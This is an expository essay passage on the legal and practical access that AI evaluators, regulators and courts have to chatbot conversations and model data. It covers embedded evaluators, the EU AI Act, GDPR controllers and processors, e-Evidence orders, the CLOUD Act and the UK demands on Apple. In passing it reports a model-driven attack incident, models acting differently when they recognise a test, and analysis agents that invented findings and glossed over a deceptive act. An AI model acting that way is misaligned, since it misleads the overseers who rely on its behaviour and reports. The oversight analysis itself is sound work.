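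Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. A middle group sees more than SecureBio and can publish without approval. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the evidence to evaluators who then publish their conclusions.

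The evaluators' independence varies too. Anthropic will pay Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face about a similar role. If NVIDIA completes its purchase of Hugging Face, an evaluator inside Anthropic could belong to a company that publishes competing models.

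On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of firms but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord of September, without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

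The accord is not legally enforceable, and no law yet obliges either company to keep its evaluators. Anthropic's waiver protects METR's right to publish but does not guarantee it continued access. If Anthropic withdrew the laptops, METR could presumably still publish what it had already learned.

### What regulators can demand

The European Commission can demand access without the developer's consent. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, to supply technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance with the Act. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and request access through the model's ordinary programming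 interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 92 does not mention weights, but that phrase is broad enough to include them.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on a developer that refuses. Its power is weaker over models that a company keeps to itself, because the Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a developer puts a model on the market. After an attack like the one in July, the Commission could ask about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but OpenAI could argue that the research model responsible for most of the activity was outside the Act.

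Both articles apply to the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, so they do not directly apply to a host that only rents out servers. The Commission can get records that a developer keeps on rented servers, such as training logs, because the developer can retrieve them. It cannot get customers' prompts on Amazon Bedrock by asking the model's maker, who has no access to them. AWS must answer requests about the general-purpose models that Amazon develops, but hosting Anthropic's models does not extend that duty to them.

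EU lawmakers gave the Commission a broader power in the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. There, the Commission can also demand information from other businesses that may know about a suspected breach. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating AI companies, can send a civil investigative demand to any person who may hold relevant documents. It could therefore send one directly to a host, though the Stored Communications Act would limit what customer content the host could disclose.

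Illinois's SB 315 instead provides for yearly audits from 2028. Anthropic backed the bill, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, and in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block dangerous models. An audit duty requires the developer to admit an auditor, but under most audit laws the company chooses and pays that auditor. The auditor could examine what the developer holds or can obtain, but would have no authority over the host. If the host refused to share its access records, the auditor would have to rely on any inspection rights in the developer's contract with the host.

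### Logs that contain other people's data

OpenAI could share the July transcripts fairly easily because its own test produced them. Suppose instead that the clinic's assistant had told many patients to keep taking a dangerous tablet, and METR wanted to read the conversations.

The AI company could not give a safety researcher access to the conversations, because it never received them. The software firm could consent as the host's subscriber, but its health-privacy contract with the clinic might forbid it to show patients' words to the researcher. Under its customer agreement, AWS could not open the chats for a voluntary safety study.

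Chats in a personal account are easier to access, because the AI company stores them and its privacy policy usually allows its own staff to review some of them for safety. The company could argue that embedded evaluators who work under its direction are like those reviewers. That argument weakens as the evaluators become more independent, and independence is the main reason for inviting them. Anthropic has the right to have customer data removed from METR's publications, but a user might object to METR reading her chats at all.

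The US Stored Communications Act has no exception for an ordinary demand from a foreign regulator. If the European Commission demanded users' conversations from an American company, the company might have to choose between a European fine for refusing and liability under the Act for complying.

### Studying conversations without the users' consent

The most familiar remedy is to remove names and other identifying details, as OpenAI did in the copyright case. Heavy redaction can make conversations useless as evidence, as the judge complained about OpenAI's first version. Lighter redaction leaves more for an evaluator to study, but also more that could identify someone. If the patient's name were removed from her chat, a neighbour could still recognise her from her dizziness and the brother living with her who had begun to drink.

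Researchers can also use conversations that users agreed to share. In 2023 a group led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released a million conversations from websites where people try out chatbots. The websites' terms allow publication. The group acknowledged that many of these users were AI hobbyists and other researchers, so researchers can learn little from the collection about patients on a clinic's website. A user's consent also does not cover the people she writes about.

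Synthetic conversations, which researchers or models write, expose nobody's secrets. Artificial tasks can still reveal a lot. ExploitGym contained no customer's work, yet it led to the July incident, one of the most serious of the year. But a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, which Apollo Research cites as a reason for deeper access. The artificial setting can also make a model look worse than it is in normal use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the tests ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products.

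In the remaining method, the auditor writes a program that counts, for example, how often the assistant told a patient with side effects to keep taking a tablet. The program runs in a protected area like those that confidential computing provides, where neither the auditor nor the host can read the chats, and it releases only the total. From a total of 412, the auditor would learn something important about the assistant and almost nothing about any patient. A count can still expose someone if the group is small, so the system should block questions about a handful of people.

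OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, showed in a pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute that a developer and an evaluator could run a test together without the developer seeing the questions or the evaluator seeing the weights. But the pilot used a small old model and public questions as stand-ins, so it did not show that the method works for a large modern model or for private chats. Anthropic has also built Clio, which uses Claude to group users' conversations by topic and shows analysts only summaries of sufficiently large groups. In Anthropic's test on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. However, Anthropic runs Clio itself, so outsiders have to trust the company's account of what goes in.

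METR's investigation at OpenAI shows the risk of relying on results alone. The investigators could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One agent missed a large amount of data, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR caught these mistakes partly because its staff could check the original transcripts. An auditor who receives only a total cannot do this unless some users agree to share their conversations as a sample.

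Reporting only a count also reduces the number of people whose permission an audit needs, because a total such as 412 probably does not disclose the contents of any communication under the Stored Communications Act. The audit would still need the cooperation of whoever controls the stored chats. In the clinic's case, the software firm would have to let the program run on its account, and the host would have to supply a protected machine.

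## Whose permission counts under EU and UK law?

If the clinic were in Lyon, a French court would start from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which covers information about any identifiable person, whoever owns the computer that holds it. The American questions about third parties and common authority would hardly come up. The UK kept a nearly identical version of the GDPR when it left the EU.

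### Controllers and processors

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The clinic put the assistant on its website and decided what it was for, so it is the controller of the patient's conversation. The software firm is its processor, and so is the host, which the firm hired with the clinic's authorisation.

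Article 28 of the GDPR lets a processor handle personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, and giving data to an outsider counts as handling it. If a detective simply asked the host for the conversation, the host could not lawfully hand it over. A processor may act without the controller's instructions only where EU or national law requires it to, and it must then tell the controller first unless that law forbids it. The patient cannot enforce AWS's contractual promise not to volunteer files, but under the GDPR she could complain to the French regulator or sue the host for damages.

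Instructions must pass from the controller through each processor in the chain. The software firm in Lyon is itself a processor, so its administrator needed the clinic's instruction before switching on AWS's review mode for Claude Fable 5, which would expose patients' messages to more readers.

The patient's consent is only one of six lawful bases for using her data. The others are a contract with her, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and legitimate interests that her rights do not outweigh. Using her health information needs a further justification, such as medical care or her explicit consent. The clinic can therefore run the assistant without asking for consent. If it does ask, her consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and she must be able to withdraw it. Accepting a page of terms, as Blocker did with Dropbox, would rarely meet that standard.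 Regulators doubt that an employee can freely consent to her employer's requests, so the clinic should not rely on the receptionist's consent to read her chats.

Her consent also does less for an outsider than it would under the Stored Communications Act, where it would allow the host to release the conversation. In Lyon, the host would still need the clinic's instruction. She could more simply request a copy from the clinic under her right of access, which it must normally provide within a month, and share it herself.

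The GDPR also protects her brother, because a note about his drinking is health information about him. He can ask the clinic what it holds and complain to the regulator, though the clinic could withhold parts of the conversation to protect his sister. He cannot veto every disclosure, but he has more say than under American law, which gave him no standing.

### When the AI company decides for itself

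An AI company that only answers a business customer's questions is a processor. If it also uses the conversations to train its own models, the GDPR makes it a controller for that use, because it has chosen the purpose. It then needs its own lawful basis, and the customer needs one for passing the data on. If the software firm bought directly from Anthropic and switched on the mode that permits training, Anthropic would become a second controller of the patient's words, although neither she nor the clinic had chosen it.

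Companies usually claim a legitimate interest in training. In May 2025 a court in Cologne accepted that argument from Meta and refused to stop it from training on adult users' public posts. Private chats are a harder case, since their authors did not publish them. A legitimate interest is not enough by itself for health information, so a company would probably need patients' explicit consent to train on their chats.

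A controller also has more freedom to disclose than a processor. OpenAI is the controller of consumer ChatGPT conversations, and could cite legitimate interests or the protection of life if it reported a threat to the police. The EU's Digital Services Act may even require a report, because it obliges hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unsettled whether a chatbot is a hosting service. If it is, its provider would have less room than OpenAI had in Canada to decide that a threat was not imminent enough to report.

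### Coded comments about a failed bank

In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, arranged a rescue sale of Banco Popular that wiped out its shareholders' investments. The SRB later invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It labelled each comment with a random 33-digit code that only the SRB could match to a name, and sent 1,104 of the comments to Deloitte, which was valuing investors' losses.

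Some of the investors complained that the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them. The SRB argued that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands, and a lower EU court annulled the supervisor's decision. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, overturned that judgment in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) and sent the case back to the lower court.

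The CJEU agreed with the SRB that coded data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the people who wrote them in some other way, such as by checking the comments against other information. But the SRB lost on its privacy notice. The CJEU held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when a controller collects it, and depends on whether that controller can identify them.

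A host that stores the patient's encrypted chat without the key cannot use the first point to argue that it holds no personal data and so avoid its obligations under Article 28, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted as a draft in July, treat data as personal for a processor whenever it is personal for the controller that the processor works for. The board's reason is that companies could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing.

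The law-firm blog Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) finds this striking, because the CJEU looked at the data from Deloitte's side even though the SRB had hired Deloitte. The EDPB (2026) reported in February that participants at an event about the judgment had also disagreed over whose viewpoint should count. The judgment does not settle the matter, because Deloitte was acting as an independent valuer and may have been a controller itself. I find the board's reading more convincing for a cloud host, which stores files only for the clinic's purposes. On that reading, the host would have to store the clinic's files securely and follow its instructions, even for a file that looks like noise.

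An independent researcher is in a different position. The guidelines give the example of a hospital that sends an institute coded extracts from patients' records for the institute's own research. Whether the extracts are personal data for the institute depends on whether it could find out who the patients are. The clinic could likewise give METR coded chats, but the details in a chat might still identify the patient. The clinic would also have to tell patients, when it collects their messages, that researchers may receive them.

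Model weights can contain personal data too. In 2024 the board advised that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to be able to extract that data. If the software firm fine-tuned a model on patients' chats and someone could extract passages of those chats from it, the host would hold the weights as a processor, just as it holds the chats.

### European production orders

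Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has allowed judges in one EU country to order a service provider in another to hand over data without first going through that country's authorities. The regulation applies wherever providers store the data. A companion directive requires providers that serve the EU to name an office or representative there to receive the orders. Providers normally have ten days to respond, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to life, safety or critical infrastructure. The older European Investigation Order could take 120 days, according to the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT's *Нови европейски правила регламентират как ще се събират дигитални доказателства*.

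Investigators can get subscriber details for any crime, and a prosecutor can issue the order. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *The e-Evidence Regulation* explains that for message content and most traffic data, the crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or be on a special list. A judge must also approve orders for this data.

As a rule, the order goes to the service provider that is the controller, according to the EU's official summary on EUR-Lex. Article 5 allows investigators to approach a processor instead only if they cannot identify the controller despite reasonable efforts, or if approaching the controller might harm the investigation. The processor must then tell the controller that it has produced the data, unless the authority asks it not to. American prosecutors follow a similar preference as a matter of policy, but in the EU it is law.

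The rule assumes that the controller is itself an online service. A clinic is not, so a German judge who wanted the patient's chat would ordinarily have to send the clinic a European Investigation Order through the French authorities. The host plainly counts as a service provider. For an AI company that sells a chatbot, the answer depends on whether storing data is a "defining component" of the service, as Mondaq's *EU E-Evidence* (2026) summarises the test. It probably is, because users often return to old chats, but a chatbot that keeps no history might fall outside the definition.

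The Regulation does not require providers to decrypt data. A provider can point out that an order is incomplete or conflicts with foreign law, but it generally has no remedy against the order, as Loksa (2026) explains in *E-Evidence Regulation in Force*. Fines can reach 2% of worldwide turnover. Conflicts with foreign law matter most for American providers, because the Stored Communications Act forbids them to give content to a foreign government unless an exception applies. If a provider objects on that ground and the issuing authority upholds the order, a court in the authority's country decides.

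Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026) reported on 25 September that authorities had started to send orders, although some countries still had no implementing laws. Bulgaria had not yet decided which bodies could issue them, BNT reported, and the European Commission had opened proceedings against the country. Many orders will probably go to Ireland, because many technology companies have their European base there. Its justice minister has said that more than 600 providers could name an addressee in Ireland and that orders could number in the hundreds of thousands a year, according to The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026). At that volume, with ten days for each order, providers will struggle to check whether an authority had good reason to bypass the controller.

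### American warrants for European data

In 2013 American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails that it stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and the case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress ended the dispute in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act. Section 2713 of Title 18 of the US Code now requires a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is stored. An American parent company may control its European subsidiary's files, so a US warrant may cover the patient's chat even if it is stored in Paris.

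Under Article 48 of the GDPR, by contrast, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad remain open, including important reasons of public interest, and prosecutors can argue that fighting serious crime is one. European regulators answer that EU or member-state law must recognise the interest, so an American interest alone is not enough. A host served with a US warrant for the Lyon conversation might therefore have to choose between contempt of court in America and a European fine of up to 4% of its turnover.

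The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask the judge to modify or quash such a warrant if the customer is not American and does not live in the US, and if compliance would risk breaking the law of a foreign government that has an executive agreement with the US. As far as the published guidance shows, the EU has no such agreement, so a French patient's host would have to fall back on the general principle that courts should respect other countries' laws. American judges weigh that principle case by case and often order the provider to hand over the data anyway.

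The US Department of Justice's *Information for Providers Receiving Requests for Preservation of Data and Subscriber Information* describes agreements with the UK and Australia that let each side's investigators send orders for content to the other side's providers. The agreements lift the American ban on answering these orders. They apply to companies that store data for another provider, so they include cloud hosts. An American host may also answer a direct British demand for a subscriber's name and session times, but that demand is binding only under British law.

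Article 48 protects only personal data. For other data that cloud companies hold in the EU, Article 32 of the Data Act has applied since September 2025, and it probably covers weights from which nobody can extract personal information. The host must take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from getting such data where their access would conflict with EU or national law, including the law on trade secrets. Where no international agreement applies, the host may comply only if:

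- the foreign order is specific and gives reasons that show it is proportionate;
- a court in that country can review the host's objections;
- that court can take account of the data owner's interests under EU law.

The host must then release as little as it can and tell its customer first, unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement. A US warrant for one developer's weights could well pass this test, because the warrant specifies what it covers and the host can ask a judge to quash it. Article 32 would give more protection against a broad demand from an agency acting without a court order. It does not stop the developer from showing its own weights to a foreign government if export rules allow it.

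Cloud companies sell "sovereign" services to customers who worry about American access. AWS opened one in Germany in January 2026, staffed by EU residents and run by German companies. Amazon owns those companies, so an American court could still find that it controls their data. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French customers' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. American courts have more difficulty reaching a service owned by a European company, such as Bleu, through which Orange and Capgemini offer Microsoft's software. Keeping the encryption keys outside the host helps whoever owns the service. But if an AI assistant sends each prompt to a company in California, an American court can order that company to produce whatever it has kept. European courts can still order disclosure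 from any of these services.

### The British notices to Apple

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, can change what a provider is able to read. Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to build or keep the ability to carry out British surveillance warrants. An independent judicial commissioner must approve the notice. Even with a notice in place, reading a particular person's data still requires a warrant. Companies may not reveal that they have received a notice.

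Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to a user's online backups on the user's own devices. In January 2025 the Home Office ordered Apple to provide access, and the Washington Post revealed the order on 7 February. According to a 2025 explainer by FIPR, a British policy research group, Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users on 24 February and took the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the existence of the case secret, according to 11KBW's *Julian Milford KC and Raphael Hogarth act for Apple* (2025).

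In August 2025 the American government announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand. Ten days later Computer Weekly reported on a tribunal document based on facts that the judges had assumed for the sake of argument. Under those assumed facts, the order covered Apple customers worldwide and all data in their online accounts, including data that Advanced Data Protection did not cover. The Home Office then issued a new order, and the tribunal dismissed Apple's first case.

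Apple has since brought a second challenge. The tribunal notified Liberty (2026) and Privacy International, two campaign groups, in August 2026. Channel Insider's *Apple Challenges New UK Demand for Access to Encrypted iCloud Data* (2026) reports that the disputed notice concerns users in Britain. That limit would address the American complaint about a foreign government reaching US citizens, but not the security objection, since a weakness built for British accounts could help thieves and hostile states as well as the police. The government argues that a warrant against a suspected terrorist or child abuser is of little use if the company has designed its systems so that it cannot comply.

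A user who turned on Advanced Data Protection chose to be the only person who could open her backup. A notice removes that choice without her consent, and she may never learn why the feature disappeared. Users of chatbots that encrypt saved conversations on their devices could lose that protection in the same way, because the Act's definition of a telecommunications operator includes services that help people create, manage or store communications.

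### The clinic in Lyon

Several outsiders might want the patient's conversation, and the clinic, as controller, is the natural place for each to start.

| Who asks | Where the request goes | Whose permission counts |
|---|---|---|
| French detective, in writing | Clinic | Probably the doctor's |
| French magistrate who orders a search | Clinic | Nobody's |
| German judge | Clinic, or the host if asking the clinic might harm the investigation | Nobody's, though French authorities can object on limited grounds |
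| American prosecutor with a warrant | Host | Nobody's in the US; in the EU the request needs an international agreement or another ground for the transfer |
| Former husband's lawyer | Clinic or patient | The patient's, in practice |
| Safety researcher | Clinic | The clinic's, with the patient's consent or a research exemption |

French criminal procedure lets investigators demand records in writing from almost anyone, but a doctor's practice hands them over only if the doctor agrees. If the doctor refuses, a magistrate can search the practice with a representative of the medical profession present. Under a related safeguard in the e-Evidence Regulation, a judge can usually demand traffic data or content from a host that stores records for someone bound by professional secrecy only if that professional lives in the judge's own country, or if asking the professional might harm the investigation.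 Whether this safeguard covers the Lyon clinic depends on how the judge's own law treats medical secrets.

The former husband's lawyer has fewer ways to get the chat than he would in America, because France has no general discovery. He can ask the family court to order the production of a particular document, but the clinic can cite medical secrecy, which French criminal law protects. A clinic that gave him the chat as a favour could be prosecuted. The patient can get a copy and use it herself, for instance to show that she worried about her brother's drinking and wanted the children kept away from it. Her brother's rights would not stop her, because the GDPR does not cover what a person does with information in purely personal life. If a lawsuit takes her outside that exemption, the GDPR still allows her to use health information to make or defend a legal claim.
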